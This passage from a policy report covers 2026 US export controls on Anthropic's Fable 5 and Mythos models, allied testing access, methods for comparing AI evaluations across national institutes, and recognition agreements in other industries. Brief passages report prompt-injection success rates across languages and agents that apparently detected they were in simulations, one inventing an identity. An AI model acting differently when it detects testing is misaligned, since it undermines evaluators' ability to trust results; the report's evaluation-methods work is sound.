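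Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter exempted the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A French engineer at one of those institutions could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but the French government's cyber-defenders could not. The controls on Fable 5 stayed fully in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of exempt organisations at any time.

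On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to search its models for security problems and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models, as Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

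Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners with the government, even though it no longer needed a licence to supply them. An ally could therefore still lack access to a model after the export control on it was lifted.

Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks government measures, lists the directive as revoked and records no later action. According to Noqta (2026), a Tunisian technology site, Lutnick warned that he could reinstate the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

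### Whether online access is an export

This was, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips, as Stanciuc noted in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026). The Commerce Department imposed it with an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

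- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 permits interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations permits a licence requirement when a product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give the concern about foreign military intelligence some factual basis. But it knows of no earlier case in which the government used that concern to require a licence for every foreigner, including British and Canadian users.

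More basically, Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. When a user in Paris sends a question and gets an answer, the model's weights stay on the company's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that its supporters think BIS can't already do so.

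The government's best reply is probably that access gives away some of the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude that running version. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority plausible, though he found the facts unclear. He has also suggested that a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a controlled item, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models and named no such answers.

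Four House members from both parties also challenged the procedure. They asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 Act requires when it identifies a new technology to control. They also asked what evidence would persuade the department to lift the restriction. Kessler later told Congress that an "is informed" letter doesn't need the formal sign-off from other departments that a licence application does.

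Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. The company dropped the case once access returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, noted in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on the question of authority, so Commerce can use the same legal theory again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

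### How allied governments responded

Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies. A Trump administration official told the New York Post that exempting another country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", according to the copy in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). If the worry was that anyone could trick Fable 5 into helping with an attack, the official had a point, because some British users would try to do so. That argument is much weaker against an exemption for a single government institute with vetted staff.

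The European Commission objected through its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, added that Europe was "not a security risk" (quoted in The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*). Brussels then opened talks with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access on its own.

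At the G7 summit in Evian, representatives of several countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with American officials, mainly Lutnick. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. A scheme for companies could cover a French bank but not the French government. The talks do not seem to have produced a scheme before Washington lifted the controls for everyone.

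Few organisations can have relied heavily on Fable 5 when it was shut down in June, because it had been on sale for only three days, and they could fall back on Anthropic's older models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, overstated the event when he compared it to the 2008 financial crisis. He also warned of the risk of relying on a single provider for critical infrastructure. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would do far more harm.

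Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a real security concern, even if it was disproportionate. He disagrees with some Europeans who concluded that Washington had built a "kill switch" to use against them. The facts mostly support him, since the directive treated all foreigners alike and in practice cut off Americans too. But customers that lose access to a model need a substitute, whatever the motive for the order.

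### The request to withhold models from AISI

The problem then shifted from using models to testing them. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. According to TNW, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. TNW had not independently verified the report.

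Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard. A senior American official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before its partners received the models. According to Mint's summary of the Politico story, the official also said, "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out."

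AISI's recent record makes that last claim puzzling. It tested Mythos Preview in April, Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Perhaps American officials had gone first each time and AISI had followed soon after. AISI didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but stressed that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. Anthropic's explanation was that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations.

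The White House dropped the request in October. The Telegraph first reported this on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed it in a speech the next day. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (republished by NDTV Profit), but he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

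Neither government appears to have published the terms of the arrangement by early December. AISI therefore has no more legal right to a model than it had in September, and the independent evaluation that Burnham offered companies on 30 November was still voluntary. Anthropic's next Mythos release will test the arrangement better than any announcement, because it will show whether AISI gets the model before launch.

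### The argument about who tests first

A model that finds unknown flaws in software endangers everyone who hasn't repaired them yet. The American government runs some of the world's most valuable targets, so it wants to start repairs before more people have the model. Each additional organisation with access is another place the model's findings could leak from. The government also has legal power over American developers but not over a foreign institute or its suppliers. According to Semafor, it has already objected to one of Anthropic's partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, as too closely linked to China. Allies can also gain from an American head start, because they use much of the same software and benefit when someone fixes it.

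The allies reply that their systems have the same flaws and that attackers won't wait for the allies to catch up. They also argue that testing is worse without them. According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them before releasing the model in 2025. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, CAISI. If he is right, leaving AISI out gives Americans a less thoroughly tested model too. Chatham House adds that shutting out allied institutes weakens the shared evidence and trust that governments would need in a crisis.

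Restricting access also hurts the United States commercially. The June cut-off could undermine a flagship American programme to promote AI exports, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios that the government's willingness to cut foreign users off from America's best models showed that its decision-makers no longer considered the strategy behind the programme relevant. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, some at American companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the June curbs because the curbs made it harder to find and patch flaws.

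The British position may also be weaker than the October reversal suggests. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Washington could see a network of institutes that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

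Much of this dispute is about how long the head start lasts. A week or two lets American agencies begin their repairs and still leaves AISI time to examine the model. If the head start lasts until launch, the developer learns of AISI's findings only after the model is on the market. The security argument depends on agencies using the time to fix something. In June an American official told Axios that hardening the government's national security systems could take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Allied officials can reasonably ask which systems those are and when the work will finish.

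The argument is strongest for a model like Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards and a short list of users. It is much harder to apply to Fable 5, which both governments had tested and which was already on sale to the public.

### What an ally can do

No single measure would have solved both of the problems of 2026, as the table shows.

| Measure | Cut-off in June | Request in September |
|---|---|---|
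| Licence exception for named testers | AISI could have kept its access, but British users would still have lost theirs | No help, because the request was not an export control |
| Simultaneous access for testers | No help to users | AISI could have tested Mythos 5.1 before launch |
| Notice before a suspension | Time to switch to another model | Time to object |
| Continuity terms in contracts | A substitute that the customer had already tested | No help |
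| Domestic models | A substitute outside American control | No help in testing American models |

*A standing licence exception* would let developers keep serving named allied institutes whenever the Commerce Department restricted a model. Lutnick's annex of 26 June is a precedent, since it exempted organisations together with their foreign staff. Developers could comply easily, because they would keep a few known accounts open instead of checking the nationality of millions of users. In return, allies would probably have to accept American rules on vetting staff and choosing suppliers. However, Lutnick could change his list at any time. An exception in published regulations would be harder to remove, but it would only permit developers to share a model. They could still refuse, perhaps because the White House had asked them to.

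*Simultaneous access* means that American and allied testers start on the same day, but a short American head start might be an acceptable compromise. Suppose a model is ready on 1 March, the launch is on 31 March and AISI needs 14 days. If AISI must wait for a 30-day American review to finish, it starts on launch day. If AISI starts on 11 March, the Americans have ten days alone with the model, and AISI finishes on 24 March, which gives the developer almost a week to fix any problems AISI found.

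The drawback for the ally is that it must have testers, computing power and secure premises ready on a date the developer chooses. AISI can probably manage this, but a small institute might not. Washington could also decide that ten days is too short whenever a model is unusually good at hacking, which is when the allies would most want to see it.

An ally could make testing compulsory, but this works better when a developer is reluctant to share its model than when the developer's government is. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 launch that an institute relying on developers to volunteer "has no teeth". A British law could require a test before a model goes on sale in Britain. But if the US government told the developer not to share the model, the developer would have to delay or abandon its British launch, and Britain would still not have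 tested the model.

*Notice before a suspension* is the easiest request for Washington to grant. It could promise, for example, to give allied governments its reasons and 48 hours' warning before it cuts off a model. In June, allied users got no notice and no date for the model's return, and Lutnick's letter gave even Anthropic no specific details of the security concern. Two days would let a hospital move to another model, but would also give attackers two more days if the plan leaked. Washington would therefore probably insist on an exception for emergencies, which it could apply to almost any suspension.

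Customers can arrange *continuity terms in contracts* without Washington's agreement. Legion LegalTech claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), but lost access because a contract doesn't override a government order. A contract can still require the supplier to keep an older model running, help the customer switch and refund the unused part of a subscription. The customer has to pay for a substitute and test it beforehand, since an equally capable model that works differently could disrupt a hospital. A second American supplier protects against an order aimed at one company, as in June, but not against one that covers the whole industry.

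*Domestic models* offer the most independence but cost the most. The UK has a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund to support its own developers, and private investors have promised another £1 billion for infrastructure. On 3 June, nine days before the directive, the European Commission proposed a package that includes a second Chips Act and a scheme for grading how independent cloud and AI services are from foreign control, DigiconAsia reported. But European developers have fallen behind and lack large data centres and the electricity to run them, according to The Decoder.

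A model a year behind the best American one would still be a useful fallback for an ally, because it could handle many tasks in a hospital or a tax office. Open-weight models are cheaper still, and nobody can switch off a copy that runs on the ally's own machines, though some of the best are Chinese and raise their own security concerns. A British or open-weight model could keep a hospital's software running during a suspension, but AISI would still need Mythos 5.1 itself to find out what an attacker could do with it.

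## Making evaluation results comparable across countries

Two allied institutes can both have access to a model and test it competently, yet report very different results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes a joint exercise in which Japanese reviewers read 400 answers from one model and judged 81 of them unacceptable. An AI model that graded the same answers flagged 41. An institute relying on the human reviewers would have reported a failure rate of 20%, while one relying on the AI grader would have reported 10%. An official who receives both figures needs to know whether the institutes disagree about the model or only about how to measure it.

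### Why two institutes get different results

If two governments' institutes test whether a new model can break into a company's network, they may not be testing quite the same model. Developers update their models, and a company that hosts a model may limit how much text the model can read at once or store its weights less precisely to save money. According to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance from the Network (NAAIMES), the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts.

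The institutes may also differ on whether they test the model with its safeguards on. If the safeguards are on, the model may refuse to attack the network, and the test counts the refusal as a failure. The score then shows roughly what an ordinary user could do. With the safeguards off, it shows what someone who had bypassed them or stolen the weights could do. The same model can therefore have a 5% success rate with safeguards and a 60% rate without them, and both results can be correct.

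Each institute then chooses its tasks and settings. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how much these choices mattered in another joint exercise. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two unnamed open-weight models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. In each puzzle, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools over many steps) had to find a hidden string of text in a computer system. The institutes began with common settings and then changed one setting at a time. They measured the models' budgets in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

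| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Set of puzzles | Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on the easier set, Intercode, and 10.5% on the harder one, Cybench |
| Prompt | Two more elaborate prompts lowered Model E's Intercode score to 62–63% |
| Tools | Without the Python tool, both models found workarounds, but Model F's token use on Intercode rose roughly 120-fold |
| Token budget | Doubling it from 2.5 million barely helped Model E on Cybench, although E had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failures |
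| Temperature (the randomness of the output) | Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average Intercode score by about 39%, but had no clear effect on Model F |
| Repeated attempts | On 57% of the Intercode puzzles, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others |

The choice of puzzles mattered most. Seah and colleagues' statistical analysis showed no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing a tool. Two institutes could therefore use the same settings and still reach different conclusions about a model's hacking skill because one used Intercode and the other Cybench. The token budget may matter more for stronger models. Models E and F gained little beyond a million tokens, but NAAIMES cites AISI research in which larger budgets produced higher success rates on cyber tasks.

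The number of attempts changes what a score means. A model that solves a puzzle one time in five scores 20% if it gets one attempt, but has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The higher figure better reflects the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

Automatic graders add errors of their own. The one in the Japanese example missed 40 of the 81 unacceptable answers and never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted. All its errors favored the model, so a larger test would not have averaged them out. Across the languages in that exercise, graders most often went wrong when a model gave a warning but supplied the harmful information anyway. In the exercise with agents, one AI grader disagreed with people in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and another in 23–41%.

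Language affects both how a model behaves and how reviewers grade it. Japan's institute tried prompt injections, which are instructions meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules. They worked against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. French and English reviewers reached opposite verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection, because only the French reviewer thought the details were specific enough to use. Canadian reviewers of Cantonese answers found that some prompts meant to test malicious use were invalid under Canadian law.

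Bengio and colleagues warned that models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Seah and colleagues counted English cases in which an agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation, finding at least two for one agent and five for another. One agent invented an identity for a social security application and called the task an exercise. A model that recognises a simulation may do things it would refuse to do in real life, so an institute with a more realistic test could get a different result. Testers can't rule this out by searching for remarks about being tested, because a model may notice the test without mentioning it.

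### A joint test from start to finish

Suppose AISI and Japan's AI safety institute agree to test the model together before its release. The steps below combine the Network's guidance with lessons from the joint exercises.

1. *Fix the question.* The institutes agree which decision the result will inform and what result would change it. "Is the model dangerous?" is too vague. They can test whether it can take over a simulated network of 20 computers without human help.
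2. *Choose the tasks.* They look for tasks that are hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones and that the model is unlikely to have seen in training. They also confirm that each task is solvable.
3. *Split the tasks.* They use some tasks to improve their prompts and settings, and keep the rest unseen for the final test. NAAIMES suggests 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. At 25%, a final test of 200 tasks needs a pool of about 800, although a large pool can have a smaller share for tuning.
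4. *Write the protocol.* Before either institute receives the model, they write down the safeguards, tools, token budget, number of attempts, grading rules and method of analysis. They also agree how to choose the final prompts, and add the exact model version and host when they know them.
5. *Do a trial run.* Both institutes run the same ten tasks and compare their logs, which should reveal problems such as a missing file or a tool that works in London but not in Tokyo.
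6. *Run the full test.* Each institute runs it separately and keeps complete records of what the model read, wrote and did.
7. *Grade the answers.* People check a sample of the automatic grades without knowing what the automatic grader decided. Japan's institute recommended this after an exercise in which its reviewers could see both the automatic grade and the model's identity.
8. *Explain the differences.* The institutes compare results task by task and read the logs where they disagree. If they exclude a faulty task, they report the score with and without it.
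9. *Publish.* The report gives each institute's result, its uncertainty and any remaining disagreement. The institutes withhold details that would help an attacker.

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), UK AISI estimated that its quickest automated tests would take one to two weeks, including checks and a report, and that thorough tests by human experts could take several weeks. Developers often give access for only a short time before release, so two institutes should settle as much of the first four steps as they can before a developer offers them a model.

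### When a gap is more than chance

Suppose instead that the British and Japanese institutes each draw 200 tasks at random from the same large pool and give the model one attempt at each task. The model succeeds on 46% of the British institute's tasks and 54% of the Japanese institute's.

A different draw of tasks would have given a slightly different rate. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For a success rate p on n tasks it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3.5 percentage points for each institute. The standard error of the gap between the two rates is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. The 8-point gap is therefore 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 11% of the time. The 95% range for the true gap runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the result doesn't show that the institutes agree, either.

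With 1,000 tasks each, the standard error of the gap falls to 2.2 points, so the same 8-point gap is 3.6 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 3,000 times. The institutes would know that their methods differ in some way that affects the results, but not whether the cause was the prompt, the safeguards or the grader.

They can learn more with less work by running the same 200 tasks. Suppose the success rates are again 46% and 54%, and the results for each task are as follows.

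| | Japanese institute: success | Japanese institute: failure |
|---|---|---|
| British institute: success | 84 | 8 |
| British institute: failure | 24 | 84 |

The institutes got the same result on 168 tasks and different results on 32. If their methods were equally good at getting the model to succeed, each institute would have the only success on about 16 of the 32, with a standard error of √32/2, or 2.8. The Japanese institute had 24, which is 8 more than expected, or 2.8 standard errors. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time.

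The paired comparison is more sensitive because neither institute can draw an easier set of tasks. This advantage depends on the model mostly succeeding and failing on the same tasks at both institutes, which is likely if they are testing the same model. Staff can also read the logs for the 32 tasks to look for a cause. If the model refused 15 of them in London and none in Tokyo, the safeguards were probably set differently. The institutes should also run each task several times, because a model often fails a task it solved earlier. In the hacking exercise, the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

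If the institutes find the cause, fix it and both report 54%, they have shown that they can repeat the measurement, but both could be making the same mistake. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle were to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any institute that used the puzzle without correcting it would probably have underestimated the model.

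Even a flawless set of puzzles may not measure danger. A real attacker has to choose a target, avoid its defenders and cope with a system that nobody designed to be solvable. A model could solve the puzzles and still be bad at all of this. It could also do badly on the kind of hacking tested but well on a kind the test left out. AISI can't safely test whether a model would cause a disaster, so it uses substitute tasks and asks experts to check that they resemble a real path to harm. It also compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies are slow, but they come much closer to measuring danger than a matching score from a second institute does.

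### The Network's joint exercises

The Network has published three joint exercises, and the table divides the third into its two parts.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading and general knowledge | 14 in the knowledge test |
| Second, early 2025 | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts on five kinds of harm | 10 |
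| Third, 2025: fraud and data leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed models in the main test | 156 agent tasks per language | 9 |
| Third, 2025: hacking | UK, EU AI Office, Australia | Two unnamed open-weight models | 119 puzzles | Not compared |

Experts from the three institutes used the pilot to learn how to run a test together, knowing that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy to distinguish good models (Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*). They met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, according to NIST.

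In the second exercise, reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. More than 80% of the mismatches between English and another language came from real differences in the answers, and the rest came from reviewers' judgement. But the reviewers were not always consistent. South Korea's institute saw significant disagreements among four reviewers, and some changed their minds when they reread an answer.

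Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* concludes that institutes should set their grading criteria in advance and use common testing infrastructure. Common software removes accidental differences, but its bugs can affect every institute's results, as flaws in a shared test would.

Agents passed the fraud and data-leak tests much less often, on average about 46% and 23% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret as measures of safety because an agent could fail by helping with a fraud, but also by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use a tool. Reviewers also disagreed about what was harmful, for example whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

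The main test ran each of the 156 tasks only once per model and language. If institutes treated two languages as separate samples, they would need a gap of about 11 points to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. Each language used translations of the same tasks, so a paired comparison could have detected smaller gaps.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran its models. Kenya's institute graded answers in one exercise and wrote new fraud tasks in the next, but no record shows that it ran a model. The paper also cites the EU's AI Office as a body that ran tests that others had designed. An official should therefore ask what a country's institute did before counting its name on a joint report as independent confirmation.

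The reports on the second and third exercises do not list the United States as a participant, although the hacking tests used a version of Cybench that CAISI had prepared. The exercises mostly used open-weight models that were already public and were meant mainly to improve testing methods, so none of them shows how the members would handle a dangerous model under time pressure.

### Tests by the American and British institutes

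Testing by the American and British institutes came closer to real release decisions. In November 2024 they published results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. They worked in parallel, running "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). They then tested OpenAI's o1 before its December release, during a limited period of access (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*).

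By running different tests, the two institutes can cover more risks in the same time, which is sensible when a developer gives only brief access. But the results don't show whether the institutes would get the same result on the same test. As a reasonable compromise, each institute could spend most of its time on its speciality, and both could run a small set of common tasks.

### The Network's guidance and open questions

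The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego, members dropped its old name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and narrowed its focus to measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The UK is coordinating the Network's work in 2026.

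UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. Evaluators should state their purpose, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check the quality of their results, report uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. They should also match test conditions to the evaluation's purpose, report each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Few testers would object to these points. The US government also published the list, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

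The July 2026 guidance recommends that evaluators always grade answers in the same way, but lets them vary how they obtain the answers. An institute that wants to rank ten models might give them all the same prompt, while one that wants to know how dangerous a single model could be should look for the prompt that works best on that model. Officials should not compare a score from one institute's ranking with a score that another institute obtained using the best prompt it could find.

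The guidance covers existing automated tests, such as sets of questions whose answers are graded by another AI model. It leaves out agent tests, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. These are what a government most needs to assess a model that can carry out cyber-attacks. The members plan to work on agent tests next.

The institutes also listed five questions on which they had not agreed. Individual institutes have since published their own answers to three of these questions, and the UK AI Security Institute summarises those answers.

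- *Should every test start from a theory of how an ability could lead to harm?* Such a theory connects a score to a real danger, but some useful tests simply measure general ability.
- *What should an institute with few resources test first?* The French institute suggests identifying the decision that the test will inform, then running quick tests to see whether a longer one is worthwhile.
- *How much should institutes publish?* The Canadian institute favours as much openness as possible, except for details that would enable misuse or let developers train on the test.
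- *How strictly should reports follow a template?* The members reached no consensus because evaluations vary so much.
- *How should institutes test a whole AI system, including its tools and software, instead of the model alone?* The Singaporean institute recommends realistic test environments and a mixture of automatic and human grading.

Agreeing on a reporting template is probably the most urgent task for allies that want to use each other's evaluation results. A short list of required fields, including the model version, safeguards, token budget and number of attempts, would let an official see at once whether two scores are comparable.

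### Checking a foreign result

An official can use these questions to decide whether a foreign report answers a domestic question. Even if it does, the law may not let the official accept it.

1. What decision was the test meant to inform, and is ours the same?
2. Did the institute test the version that people here will use, from the same host and with the same tools?
3. Were the safeguards on or off, and which setting matches our concern?
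4. How hard did the institute try to get the model to succeed, and would a real attacker have more time, money or attempts?
5. Who or what graded the answers, and how often did people disagree with the grades?
6. Did the test cover our languages, and did the graders apply standards that fit our law?
7. How large is the uncertainty, and does the range cross the level at which we would act?
8. Did anyone read the logs for faults, cheating and signs that the model had detected the test?
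9. What evidence connects the score to real harm?
10. Who ran the test, and could the developer or a government stop the institute from publishing a finding?
11. Can our own institute repeat some of the same tasks?

Suppose a Canadian official would act if a model succeeded in at least half of a set of simulated attacks. A British report gives a success rate of 46% on 200 English tasks, with safeguards on and one attempt per task. The 95% range is roughly 39–53%, so the report doesn't show that the model is below the Canadian threshold. It also doesn't show whether the safeguards work in French or what an attacker could do with ten attempts. Canada's institute could ask for the British logs, repeat the 200 tasks in French and allow ten attempts at each. That would be much less work than designing a new test, and it would provide the missing information that matters most to Canada.

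## How recognition agreements have worked in other industries

An official who rechecks every foreign test report saves only part of the work of testing. Regulators in four other industries have gone further by agreeing in advance to rely on one another's results, though each keeps part of the decision.

| Arrangement | What countries accept from each other | What each country still decides |
|---|---|---|
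| Common Criteria (IT security) | Certificates, mostly up to a low level of assurance | Whether to buy the product, and which products may protect secrets |
| Mutual Acceptance of Data (chemicals) | Test data | How dangerous the chemical is and whether to allow it |
| EU–US annex (medicine factories) | Factual findings from inspections | Whether to approve a medicine or act against a factory |
| Aviation agreements | Much of the work of certifying a design | Whether to validate the design and let the aircraft fly |

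### Common Criteria for IT security

The closest parallel to a frontier AI evaluation is a security test of a product such as a firewall. European countries, the United States and Canada once had separate criteria for these tests. They merged the criteria into a single standard, the Common Criteria, which made it possible to recognise each other's results, according to the standard's official introduction. An independent laboratory tests the product, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

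The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement had 31 member countries by 2023, according to NIAP (2023), the body that runs the American scheme. Some members issue certificates, and other members periodically check their procedures. The rest only accept certificates, as Cyprus has done since it joined in August 2025 (Common Criteria, *News and Events*, 2025). A country without its own testing scheme can therefore take part, but it relies on other members' results and contributes none.

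The criteria have seven levels of assurance, EAL1 to EAL7, which measure how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Under the 2000 arrangement, members recognised certificates up to EAL4. Under the 2014 version, they recognise certificates only up to EAL2 unless the product meets a "collaborative protection profile" (BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*). Governments, manufacturers and laboratories write each profile together, setting requirements for one type of product, such as disk encryption.

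After more than a decade of working together, members reduced what they would accept. The CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* says the profiles should make results repeatable and comparable. All the members agreed on the profiles, but two objected to the EAL2 limit for everything else. Trust in one another's laboratories apparently wasn't enough without a detailed test in common.

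Governments also keep their most sensitive uses outside the arrangement. SOG-IS (1999), a parallel European agreement with the same exception, states that a country need not recognise a certificate for a product it is considering using to protect classified information. The exception covers only that use, so a government could accept a foreign certificate for a firewall in its tax office and reject it for the same firewall in its defence ministry.

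Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for what the arrangement saves. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the American scheme lacked performance measures and that it was difficult to show the scheme worked. A Cisco manager said in Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) that evaluations should take no more than six months but commonly took 10 to 18, so products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. Agencies often found that only an older version of a product was certified. These complaints are twenty years old and concern the American scheme, but any certificate for a particular version has this problem if the product changes faster than the laboratory can evaluate it.

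Certified products can also be unsafe. In 2017 Czech researchers found that Infineon security chips, some with Common Criteria certificates well above EAL4, generated encryption keys that attackers could break. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. The laboratories had examined the chips far more closely than the 2014 arrangement requires and still missed the flaw.

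### Mutual Acceptance of Data on chemicals

Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. A company that tests a chemical's toxicity to fish in one member country can submit the results in all of them. According to the OECD, regulators must accept the data if the laboratory followed the organization's test guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice.

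The guidelines tell the laboratory how to run the test, including which animals and doses to use. Good Laboratory Practice covers areas such as record-keeping and staff training, so that an inspector can later reconstruct what the laboratory did. American regulators introduced rules of this kind in the 1970s after discovering that Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory, had faked results. Each country now inspects its own laboratories, and teams from other countries check the inspectors.

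Regulators promise to accept the data but can draw their own conclusions from it, so countries can share tests without agreeing on how much risk to accept. In 2004, for example, the EU decided to take the weedkiller atrazine off the market, while the United States continued to allow it.

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the OECD's chemical safety programme, of which Mutual Acceptance of Data is only a part, saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. An earlier OECD estimate for the whole programme, from 2006–08 data, was about €177 million after deducting the cost of taking part. The OECD runs the programme and produced both estimates itself. Laboratories also use fewer animals because they don't repeat each other's tests.

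By 2020, seven countries outside the OECD, including Brazil, India and Singapore, were full participants in the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system for chemicals (APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*).

New kinds of chemicals are harder to fit into the system. Nanomaterials are made of extremely small particles, which can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. The OECD organised trial tests to find out which guidelines it had to change, and in 2013 it recommended that members apply the existing system to nanomaterials, with suitable adaptations. Six years later, it still expected nanomaterials to produce savings like those for ordinary chemicals only "eventually" (OECD).

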